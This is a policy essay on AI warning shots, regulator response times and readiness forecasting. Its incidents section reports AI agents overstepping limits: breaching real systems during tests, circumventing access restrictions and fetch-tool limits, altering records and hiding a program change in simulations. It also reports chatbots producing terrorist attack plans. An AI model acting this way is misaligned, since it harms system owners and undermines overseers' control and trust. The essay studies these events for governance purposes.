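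Forecasters can also say how many small events they expect. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel gave separate probabilities for a smaller AI harm event and for a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population. When both probabilities are low, dividing the first by the second shows roughly how many smaller events a forecaster expects for each catastrophe. A forecaster who gives nearly equal probabilities expects little warning.

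### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks fit the power-law picture best. Criminals and governments carry them out constantly, and the damage ranges from one stolen password to the loss of an essential service. In 2015 an attack on Ukrainian electricity companies cut off about 230,000 customers for a few hours. In 2021 criminals locked the billing computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used in the south-eastern United States, and the company shut the pipeline for several days. Regulators therefore have a long record of attacks from before AI systems could hack much by themselves, and they can compare current attacks with it.

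*Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), an article in Harvard University's newspaper, reports that in 2026 agents built by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic broke into hundreds of computer systems belonging to companies and public bodies in the United States and Australia. None of these breaches was a catastrophe, so limited harms have come first in this field.

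The largest cyberattacks may still have a different cause from smaller ones. Most attacks hit one organisation at a time, and the losses they cause are little help in estimating the damage from an attack that uses a flaw in software nearly everyone runs. Frequent small attacks can also make people less alert. If the number of breaches rises by a few per cent every month, a minister has no obvious reason to change policy in any particular month.

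### Biological attacks

Attacks with biological or chemical weapons are so rare that there is almost no sequence of attacks to study. The best-known cases that the Combating Terrorism Center discusses are the Aum Shinrikyo cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, which killed 13 people, and the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001, which killed five. Neither weapon spreads from person to person, so these small death tolls are poor evidence of how many people an engineered virus would kill. That depends mainly on whether each infected person infects, on average, more or fewer than one other.

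The official also cannot wait for more cases. Specialists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or about one every 330 years. They estimated that the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on a written test, which is still only about one every 67 years. Small biological attacks might be more common, but a failed attempt usually leaves nothing to notice, and the first successful one might be large.

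Smaller AI-assisted harms of other kinds exist. For *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. Juelich also reports that in November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked, including bombings and strikes on the electrical grid.

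These findings show that people want to misuse AI and that safeguards often fail to stop them, and both are relevant to biological attacks. They don't show how close anyone is to making a virus, because planning a bombing requires none of the same laboratory work. There may be no small biological disasters to provide that evidence, so the official has to rely on trials such as Active Site's, where researchers can safely watch novices fail.

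### Loss of control

An AI system that pursued its own goals might choose whether to reveal itself, which a virus or ordinary software cannot do. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that there would therefore be no warning. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." A superintelligence is a system far more capable than any human. They argue that one able to defeat humanity could also see that a clumsy early attempt would get it shut down, so it would wait.

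Others argue that weaker systems would attempt large harms before stronger ones do, and fail. Developers replace their models every few months, and a model that expected its successor to have different goals would have a reason to act while it still could, even if it would probably fail. AI abilities are also uneven, so a system might be excellent at breaking into computers but bad at judging whether it would be caught.

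Suppose a system acts only when it estimates its chance of success at 90% or more. If its estimates are accurate, its first attempt will fail at most one time in ten, so people would probably see no failure before a success. If it's badly overconfident and its real chance is 10%, an average of nine attempts would fail before one succeeded. The disagreement is therefore largely about how accurately the first systems that would try to escape control will estimate their chances, and how much they would lose by waiting.

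Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a system much weaker than a superintelligence could cause a disaster. They doubt that people would respond by restricting superintelligence, because the system responsible would obviously not be superintelligent. This part of their argument is about human institutions, so history offers more evidence on it than on the rest.

### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

AI systems have acted against instructions in simulations and, more recently, on other people's computers. Anthropic found that leading models took harmful actions in invented scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. It has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour in the blackmail tests. In later simulated case studies, agents altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person to act for them.

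In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. One explanation was that the models had believed all their targets were simulated. Anthropic tested this by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real. Mythos 5 still attacked them, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real-world harm.

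Anthropic's assessment of these incidents was otherwise fairly mild. The models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop the task, did not try to hide the evidence and did not coordinate with other agents.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of less serious cases. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, briefed the White House and notified the agencies.

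These events led to action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that detects when a model is aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The Indian news agency IANS reports in *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) that the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems. According to Pazzanese, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, and OpenAI said in September that it would pause training of its most advanced models.

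This is encouraging for someone who expects gradual harm. The failures were small, people found them, and companies changed their practices within months. This record is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, because they also expect weak systems to make visible mistakes. A system that made a serious, concealed attempt to escape control and failed would separate the two views. The hidden program change in Anthropic's case studies is a very mild, simulated version of that. The real incidents don't qualify, since the models concealed nothing and were mostly pursuing the tasks they were given.

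Blanchette and Vaast, in *Cyber attacks?*, object to relying on this cycle of failure and repair. They discuss an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which called for slower progress and cited agents that breached Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and coordinated online. They argue that companies should use any slowdown to practise imagining unlikely but severe failures, because fixing each failure after it happens leaves them exposed to the next. The October cases give this argument some support. After an incident in which models reached systems they were not supposed to touch, Anthropic found several other ways they had done so.

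### Do people act on warning shots?

A *warning shot* is a limited harmful event or near miss that alerts people to a larger danger of the same kind. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists 12 events from other technologies that activists have used to argue for new policies. It rates each event's harm and its relevance to the danger the activists had in mind. The table shows seven of these events.

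| Event | Harm | Relevance | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979 | Too small to measure | High | Tighter safety rules; no new US nuclear plants begun for decades |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Significant in one region | High | A global treaty in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible |
| Chernobyl reactor explosion, 1986 | About 30 early deaths and a disputed estimate of 9,000 later ones | High | Italy closed its nuclear plants; two new treaties on nuclear accidents |
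| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 1989 | Significant locally | High | A US law in 1990 phasing in double hulls for oil tankers |
| Mad cow disease, 1995 | Significant in one region | Low | Growing opposition to genetically modified food and a de facto EU moratorium |
| Cloning of Dolly the sheep, 1997 | None | Low | The same opposition and moratorium |
| COVID-19 and the theory that it leaked from a laboratory, 2019 | Millions of deaths | Unclear | Some efforts to ban risky virus research, but no significant change |

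Ten of the 12 entries list some change in policy or practice. That proportion overstates how often people respond, because events that led to nothing are easier to forget and less likely to be listed. AI Impacts also cautions that it studied some cases much less thoroughly than others.

The size of the response has little to do with the size of the harm. The Three Mile Island accident did no measurable harm to people, yet it helped stop the nuclear industry from building new plants. Rules for dangerous virus research have changed little since COVID-19, which killed millions. Preparation seems to explain more. Before Three Mile Island, the United States already had a nuclear regulator and was tightening its rules, and companies had cancelled many planned plants. Scientists had predicted that certain chemicals would destroy ozone, so they knew what the ozone hole meant when they measured it,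 whereas the origin of COVID-19 is still unsettled.

One warning may also not be enough to bring about a law. In 1964 Americans learned that researchers in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. Congress held hearings and more hospitals set up review committees, but Congress did not pass a law protecting research subjects until 1974, after two more scandals. Researchers had deliberately infected children with hepatitis, and doctors had left black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

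Contributors to AI safety forums often argue that people learn from a disaster only if they already understand what it would mean. For example, if a student used a chatbot to make a virus, the first reports would describe an unusual flu season. Then people might suspect a farm, a foreign government or a laboratory accident. Investigators might never find the student's conversations with the chatbot, or might find them a year later, when most people had already settled on an explanation and were arguing about something else. A cyberattack by an AI agent is easier to trace, because investigators can sometimes recognise the agent by its speed, and the company that runs it may have records.

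Even when people identify the cause, they may draw the wrong lesson. Senior US officials responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by pushing for an attack on Iraq. The Combating Terrorism Center explains that these officials had been so preoccupied with hostile states that they discounted al-Qaeda. It adds that the anthrax letters a few weeks later greatly influenced President Bush and his war cabinet. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the same episode and suggest that after an AI-assisted biological attack, AI companies might argue they need to build stronger systems faster to defend against the next one.

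Regulators could also overreact or respond to the wrong risk. A 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense warns that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack could bring "unpredictable, heavy-handed regulations", such as compulsory data collection and limits on distributing models. If the attack were a bombing, such rules might do nothing about viruses. Similarly, mad cow disease contributed to opposition to genetically modified food, even though the disease had nothing to do with genetic modification.

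People can also respond to the right danger without being able to fix it. *If Anyone Builds It* compares AI with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, traced the fire to its probable cause and changed the design. When an AI system misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what produced it. Anthropic's new program for blocking escapes is open to the same criticism, because it stops the action but leaves the tendency in place. The edited transcript is a partial counterexample, because it was a small experiment on the cause of the behaviour and weakened the convenient explanation that the model had simply treated everything as unreal.

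When an incident suddenly draws parliament's attention, a health ministry has a better chance of getting the right response if it has already drafted a bill and explained in public what kind of incident would justify it.

### Nine predictions that events can test

Most claims about warning shots are hard to check because nobody says beforehand what would count as one. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center in October 2026, however, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack involving AI may occur. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and try to work out how it came about.

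One of the researchers, the computer scientist Stephen Casper, defined a major event in an interview with Pazzanese as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These figures match thresholds in some AI laws. Casper also described a prediction that the attack will probably involve either an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run, or a poorly safeguarded *closed-weight* model, which a company keeps on its own computers.

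An attack through a well-safeguarded closed model would count against this prediction. But any successful attack makes the safeguards look poor in hindsight. For a fair test, someone independent would have to rate each company's safeguards now and use that rating to judge the prediction after an attack.

Analysts can also use the definition to test whether small harms come first. If the power law holds and the smallest attack that counts kills one person, an exponent of 1 implies an average of 49 smaller AI-enabled attacks before the first that kills at least 50, and a 2% chance that the first attack is that large. An exponent of 0.5 implies an average of about six smaller attacks and a 14% chance. The case for gradual harm therefore weakens noticeably if the first known attack is a major one, and strengthens if dozens of minor attacks precede the first major one. Analysts should count cyber,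 biological and conventional attacks separately, because otherwise AI-planned bombings would make biological harm look gradual. They would also need to agree how much AI help makes an attack "AI-enabled".

Casper said that the paper aimed to help prevent the first attack and to make the discussion after it better informed, so that nobody repeats the attack. The second aim directly addresses the forum argument, because people who have read the predictions will have some understanding of the attack when it happens. Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, also co-wrote the paper.

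### When going slowly is worth the cost

If small harms come first, expanding a technology gradually should reveal its dangers in time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this intuition mathematically. It distinguishes learning by doing, in which a firm discovers a technology's effects by using more of it, from learning by waiting, in which effects become clear as time passes. Learning by doing risks committing society to something dangerous, while waiting postpones the benefits.

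Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being safe. At full scale, it brings society a gain of 10 a year if it is safe and a loss of 30 a year if it is dangerous. At one-tenth of full scale, the gain or loss is a tenth as large. Everyone learns after one year whether the technology is safe, whatever the scale. The table compares the expected total gain or loss over two years.

| | Full scale from the start | One-tenth scale for a year, then decide |
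|---|---|---|
| Nobody can scale it back | 4 | 7.6 |
| People can shut it down after a year | 10 | 8.2 |

If people can undo the expansion, they should start at full scale, because the worst outcome is one bad year. If they can't, they do better to start small, because they can then stop near one-tenth of full scale, and that option is worth more than the benefits society gives up in the first year. Irreversibility therefore matters so much in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, where the scale of the technology can never fall.

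The firm's preference may differ from society's. In the model, the firm's payoff is u = g(v), where v is society's payoff and g is a curve that gets steeper as v rises, so the firm gives gains more weight than losses. Suppose it receives society's full gain but bears only half the loss. When nobody can scale the technology back, starting at full scale is worth 10 to the firm and starting small is worth 8.2, so it will start at full scale, though society would prefer it not to.

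The regulator doesn't know how much the firm already knows, or how far its interests differ from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each possible policy by the worst result any firm could produce under it, and choose the policy whose worst result is least bad. That policy is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the firm may have expanded by each date, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives. The firm pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it.

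The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast she would expand the technology if she controlled it herself and had only her own information. No policy can guarantee society a better outcome than that choice would, since the firm might know nothing that she doesn't. The rest of the proof shows that the cap never gives society a worse one. If the firm expands as fast as the cap allows, the result is what the regulator would have chosen. If it goes slower, it has found a reason for caution, and society should share that caution because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is.

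Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, then of the policies with the best worst case, this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. That matters because a firm that expects the rules to change can adjust its behaviour to influence them. In an extension, they let a dangerous technology become safe over time, for example if researchers find a vaccine or a government passes a law. Waiting then has an additional benefit, and an adjusted speed limit is still the best policy.

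The results depend on strong assumptions:

- The technology is simply good or bad, and everyone begins with the same estimate of which.
- A single firm controls it and can never reduce its scale.
- The firm knows at least as much as the regulator.
- The firm is at least as willing to take risks as society is.
- The regulator can observe the scale and enforce the cap completely.

Several of these fit AI badly. Companies and countries compete, so a cap on one firm may only hand the lead to another. People haven't agreed on how to measure scale, which could mean computing power, number of users or the strength of the model. Some expansions can also be reversed. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, although people keep the knowledge they gained from it. It can't recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have copied it, so the argument for going slowly is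 strongest for open-weight releases. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

The example also shows that starting slowly is wasteful if the danger becomes visible only at full scale. A year at one-tenth scale then reveals nothing, so the regulator still has to decide without knowing the danger, and the expected total falls to 2.2, compared with 4 for starting at full scale. An AI model's ability to help with a virus may be like this if people wait for attacks to reveal it, because limited use might produce no attack at all. Slowing the release would then help the regulator only if somebody used the extra time to run trials or build safeguards. For cyberattacks, where limited use quickly produces limited harm, a gradual release could be informative by itself.

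In the June 2026 version of their paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that a well-known 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The following month, Anthropic disclosed its first breaches of real systems. The company reported that the damage in the later cases was still minimal, but under an adaptive limit a regulator could lower the cap in response to such reports without waiting for the damage to grow.

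## How much time does a regulator need, and can its readiness be forecast?

A regulator can quickly lower a limit on a risky technology only if the law already gives her that power and she has staff who can read the companies' reports and enforce the change. If she lacks either, getting it may take longer than the warning allows. Forecasters can estimate this delay, though they have put much less work into doing so than into predicting AI capabilities.

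### From a warning to a working safeguard

Some warning time passes before the response begins, because somebody has to notice the danger and then decide to act. Government routines can delay the first step. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. The health official's identity-checking rule takes 24 months, so to finish it in time she would have to start as soon as the danger entered the assessment.

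Regulators take longer to decide when people disagree about whether a model is dangerous yet. AI companies publish different thresholds, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

Response time starts when the official decides to act. She then needs a law, people to apply it, and a system of checks that companies can use. Suppose the law takes 12 months, hiring takes eight, and setting up the checks takes four. Done one after another, these steps take 24 months. If the ministry hires people while parliament debates the bill, they take 16.

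Passing a law is often the slowest step. An agency that already has the power to act can skip it. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department used existing export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The table shows how long four new safeguards took.

| Safeguard | Formal start | Date of effect | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: duty to report serious incidents | European Commission's proposal, April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 |
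| New York's RAISE Act: safety plans and incident reports | Bill, March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| US rule on screening orders for synthetic DNA | Presidential order, October 2023 | Due April 2025 | 18 |
| California's SB 53: safety plans and incident reports | Bill, January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |

The AI Act took 39 months to become law, and the reporting duty applied two years after that. ChatGPT did not exist when the Commission proposed the Act, so negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models later. The two state laws were faster partly because they mostly require companies to publish documents and report incidents. California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Counting from the introduction of that bill, California took 23 months.

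The DNA rule is closest to what a health ministry would need, but it covered only buyers spending federal research money. In May 2025, days after the rule was due to take effect, the president issued a new order requiring officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, a deadline they missed.

Other safeguards never take effect. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a US rule that would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. It estimates that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. A forecaster who looks only at laws that took effect will therefore expect governments to be faster and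 more reliable than they are.

### The chance of being late

Suppose forecasters give a dangerous ability a median arrival time of 24 months, with an 80% chance of arriving between about 10 and 60 months from now. A *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the arrival time follows a bell curve, fits these figures well. Under it, the ability is as likely to arrive in less than 12 months (half the median) as in more than 48 months (twice the median).

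If a response begun today takes R months, the chance that the ability arrives first is

Φ((ln R − ln 24) / 0.7),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, and 0.7 sets the width of the forecast.

| Length of a response begun today | Chance that it is late |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 2% |
| 12 months | 16% |
| 18 months | 34% |
| 24 months | 50% |
| 36 months | 72% |

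If the ministry waits six months before starting an 18-month response, the chance of being late rises from 34% to 50%. Hiring people while parliament debates the bill cuts the official's response from 24 months to 16 and her chance of being late from 50% to 28%.

The table assumes that the regulator knows how long her response will take. If 18 months is only a median, with an 80% range of about nine to 34 months, the chance of being late rises from 34% to 37%. The same relative uncertainty about a six-month response more than doubles its chance of being late, from 2.4% to 5.4%. The possibility that the rule never takes effect matters more. If the chance of that is one in five, the 18-month response has a 47% chance of leaving people unprotected when the ability arrives.

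Waiting for a precursor works only if the response is quick. If a precursor appears six months before the dangerous ability and the ministry starts an 18-month response that day, the safeguard will be 12 months late. A six-month response would be just in time, so the official can prepare quick measures and hold them until she sees the precursor. For the identity-checking rule, this might mean passing the law now and asking companies for voluntary checks if a precursor appears before the compulsory system is ready.

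### Rating a government against many possible crises

That whole calculation depends on an arrival forecast. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* offers a way to examine readiness without one. It cites Britain's experience with pandemics. Influenza topped the government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the resulting plans did not allow for a virus that people could spread without having symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. The paper therefore focuses on what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises.

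They begin by collecting scenarios in four classes: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and the use of AI to concentrate power. Each class has three yes-or-no axes, which give eight combinations. For biology, the axes are whether somebody intends the harm, whether that person has authority to use the AI for that purpose, and whether access is widespread. The official's worry, a stranger misusing a public chatbot, combines intended harm, no authority and widespread access.

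The researchers choose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood. They want to avoid repeating a problem in the United States, where 12 of the 15 scenarios in an official planning set involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

They then describe what a government can do as a function applied to a target. "Contain" and "deployment", for example, make the ability to cut off a model that people are already using. The full list has 65 such pairs. For every pair and scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions, which the researchers call gates:

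- Does the crisis create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

Raters also score effectiveness and harmful side effects, each from 1 to 3.

The last step is to choose a decision rule, which turns the ratings into priorities. Suppose someone has started an epidemic with a public model's help. A rater might judge that cutting off the model would be partly effective (2) and have no substitute, but would cause severe side effects (3) because hospitals depend on the model. The capability to cut off the model would then fail the "no-regret" rule, which allows side effects of at most 2, but pass a rule that prioritizes effective capabilities with no substitute.

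In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of the 65 capabilities themselves. They compared what each class of crisis required with what a government could improvise.

| Class of crisis | Gap between need and what a government could improvise |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 62% |
| Concentration of power | 57% |
| Biological attack | 38% |
| Cyberattack | 36% |

Biological attacks and cyberattacks have smaller gaps because governments can partly rely on existing institutions. Loss of control is also harder to prepare for because some of its scenarios require 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If a government had a 90% chance of having each of the 12 ready, and these chances were independent, it would have all of them ready only 28% of the time. If a crisis required only three, the government would have all of them ready 73% of the time.

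Most decision rules produced similar rankings. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly all of them, so a government could start on both before deciding on its attitude to risk. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright, which mobilisation could do in 4% of scenarios and cutting off deployed models in 32%.

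These results mainly demonstrate the method. At most two people rated each capability, and they judged a generic competent government, so the percentages do not describe any real country. The choice of scenarios also implicitly weights the rankings. If the library contains many severe, fast-moving crises, capabilities suited to them will rank highly even though nobody has judged such crises likely.

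The smaller biological gap offers the health official limited reassurance, because the method covers crises that have already begun, when hospitals, laboratories and the police can all help. Her identity-checking rule is meant to prevent a crisis, and a ministry that handles outbreaks well may be no faster at passing the rule. She could adapt the method by replacing the yes-or-no question about improvising with one that asks for an estimate in months, which she could then use in the lognormal formula.

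### How ready are governments now?

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% of 111 national security practitioners surveyed named speed of response as a main shortfall in defending against AI threats. Legal and regulatory frameworks were named by 48%, and coordination between government and companies by 38%. One respondent said, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." The survey was conducted between April and July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of the respondents, 87% were working or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

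Respondents also said that no institution had a mechanism for acting on a warning sign of lost control. This matches the pilot's result, though both rest on judgement. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, which would be hard for an official to plan around. The lack of a mechanism is easier to fix, because a government can create one without agreeing on the probability.

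The survey allows a rough comparison of warning time with response time for biological weapons. The Institute for Security and Technology's summary page, *AI and the Future of National Security*, reports that 33% of respondents said AI already meaningfully increased the risk of bioweapon development, and another 37% expected it to within two or three years. A rule that takes 24 months to make, if begun now, would be late if the first group is right and would have at most a year to spare if the second is.

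The summary page also shows why deciding could take a long time. On cybersecurity, 93% of respondents wanted some regulatory standard, but they disagreed about its form: 36% wanted a mix of federal and sector rules, 31% wanted separate standards for each sector, and 26% wanted mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. A forecaster who saw only the 93% figure would expect a law much sooner than one who also saw this split.

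The survey is limited by its sample, which was not random and consisted almost entirely of people who had already worked on AI policy or risk. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, also supported the project. Respondents named speed as a shortfall, but readers can't work out from that how many months a response would take.

The agencies that would have to respond have different weaknesses. The American one began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now abbreviated CAISSI. It belongs to the Commerce Department, but officials there have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Another version of the same report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), calls the centre "tiny" and adds that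 it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Earlier, in June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its test results. Without those results, outsiders lose one way to notice a precursor.

The think tank IFP puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million and considers this too little for the centre's duties. Active Site's trial with novices cost $1.9 million, so running a similar trial every six months, as METR's article proposes, would take about a quarter of that budget.

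Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to put the centre into law. FedScoop reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising the centre's funding to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody could know exactly what the centre would need. A readiness forecast could help by showing which step a larger budget would shorten. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the bill would protect the centre from political interference and might attract better staff, but would mostly let it continue its present work.

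Winter and Bullock estimate that Britain's AISI has about ten times the American centre's funding. Two successive governments have also made hiring researchers from leading AI companies one of its performance targets. But it began without statutory powers and has relied on companies' consent to test their models. If it found a dangerous ability, other parts of government would have to supply the legal power to act.

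Since August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order its withdrawal from the European market and fine the company. But the AI Office has trouble hiring. Winter and Bullock report that both the EU and the United States struggle to fill important AI posts, because companies can pay many times a government salary and official hiring is slow. Political pressure to represent all member states' nationalities further constrains hiring in the EU. Most leading developers are also American, which limits what European officials can learn about models before release.

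### Forecasting what governments will do

A ministry can forecast its own readiness by posing a question with a checkable answer for each step. Suppose forecasters give a 60% chance that the identity-checking law passes within 12 months, a 70% chance that, if it does, the ministry hires enough inspectors by month 20, and an 80% chance that, if both happen, the checks work by month 24. The chance of being ready on time is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%, well below the 60% chance that the law passes.

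Few people have made such forecasts. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?*, proposes four questions to start with. The most relevant is how likely US law is, by the end of 2028, to require independent tests of some AI systems before release and to bar companies from releasing any system that reaches a stated threshold unless it passes further audits. Those audits would check whether users can draw out the dangerous ability and how easily someone could get hold of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. A follow-up question is whether such a law would also require tests for intentional deception.

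Another question concerns companies. If a leading developer has a model by the end of 2026 that would reach OpenAI's "critical" threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, what is the chance that at least one such developer will break a material safety commitment by the end of 2027? The post counts formally weakening a commitment as breaking it. Anthropic has already changed its policy in a way that might qualify. *Capability-Based Planning* notes that, since February 2026, the policy has made any slowdown depend on rivals taking measures that others can verify. A regulator relying on companies' promises until her rule takes effect would want to know how often companies change them.

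The remaining question was whether Anthropic's independent trust would appoint as many directors as it could by the end of 2025, including people with expertise in AI safety or security. This question is precise and checkable, but knowing the answer would do little to help the official judge whether a safeguard will be ready. The question about US law is more useful, but even if Congress passed the law, regulators could lack the staff to apply it.

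The post doubts that superforecasters' skill carries over to the AI questions that matter most for decisions. There is more reason to hope it carries over to governance, because legislatures have a long record of passing, delaying and rejecting bills. Winter and Bullock point out that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Forecasters can start from a figure like that, but they have no comparable record for AI capabilities such as coaching novices in virology.

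The people responsible for a regulator's readiness can deliberately prove a forecast of it wrong, which is much less true of forecasts of when a capability will arrive. If a minister hears that her ministry will probably miss its date and doubles the hiring budget, the forecast may turn out wrong because it was useful. To judge the forecasters fairly, someone has to record what policy they assumed. A ministry also has a motive to be optimistic about its own speed, which is a good reason to ask outsiders for the forecast.

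### How a response can become impossible

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the time a response takes, treated as fixed so far, can grow while the official waits, to the point where no response works. He considers governments that may one day want to stop the training of more powerful AI. They would cap the computation used in any training run, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that gets round the cap, and check that other countries did the same.

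Barnett identifies 15 developments that would weaken this plan and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model, releases one, or releases one that can run and copy itself without people; training methods become more efficient; a new approach to AI makes computation limits obsolete |
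| Difficult | AI chips spread beyond anyone's ability to track them; chip production spreads; developers learn to train large models across many small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; world power becomes more divided |
| Reversible | People learn to defeat the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; governments are unwilling to punish violations |

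A limit on training computation that is strict enough when officials begin drafting it could be far too loose by the time it takes effect, because training is becoming more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. Over a 24-month response, it would fall by a factor of between nine and 3,600.

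Containing a dangerous model is also much harder than preventing its creation. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few in a single cluster. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even if a company deleted its model, nobody could prove to a rival country that no copy survived.

Barnett doubts that anyone can identify the points of no return beforehand, and so advises governments to act early. The recommended measures include tracking chips, requiring new ones to report their location, keeping chip production concentrated, and making developers report capabilities and incidents. This uncertainty is a reasonable argument for starting early on measures that are cheap and take a long time to build. It is a weaker argument for expensive ones, because "nobody knows when it will be too late" applies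 equally in every year and so doesn't help a government choose when to act. Barnett gives no probabilities, but several of the developments Barnett describes would make good forecasting questions, such as what share of the world's AI chips will, at the end of 2028, be in data centres that governments can locate.

### Preparing without a forecast

If forecasts are unreliable, perhaps governments should get better at responding to any danger instead of trying to predict particular ones. Winter and Bullock's version of this approach, "radical optionality", rests on four assumptions: within ten years, AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did; nobody knows what abilities or risks it will bring; it will have military uses that require some government oversight; and building the capacity to govern it will take years.

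One objection to regulating in anticipation is that governments have predicted technology badly and find rules hard to change afterwards. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home audio recording, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. SB 1047 had a similar weakness because it would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated the $100 million threshold much faster than the legislature.

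Winter and Bullock would avoid strict rules for now and have governments spend heavily on preparing to write good ones. Companies would report risks confidentially to government and publish information that is less sensitive, and the law would protect employees who reported dangers. Governments would test models, help companies guard them against theft, share findings with allies, and recruit a reserve of private experts for emergencies. They argue that governments should spend almost without limit on this, because the stakes are so large that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost.

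In the lognormal example, this plan amounts to shortening R for every danger at once. If it cut an 18-month response to six months, the chance of being late would fall from 34% to about 2%, even if the official never saw the forecast. But Winter and Bullock leave out one of the quickest options, broader emergency powers, because a government could abuse them. They also concede that their strategy, which gives up forecasting particular dangers, still depends on other predictions.

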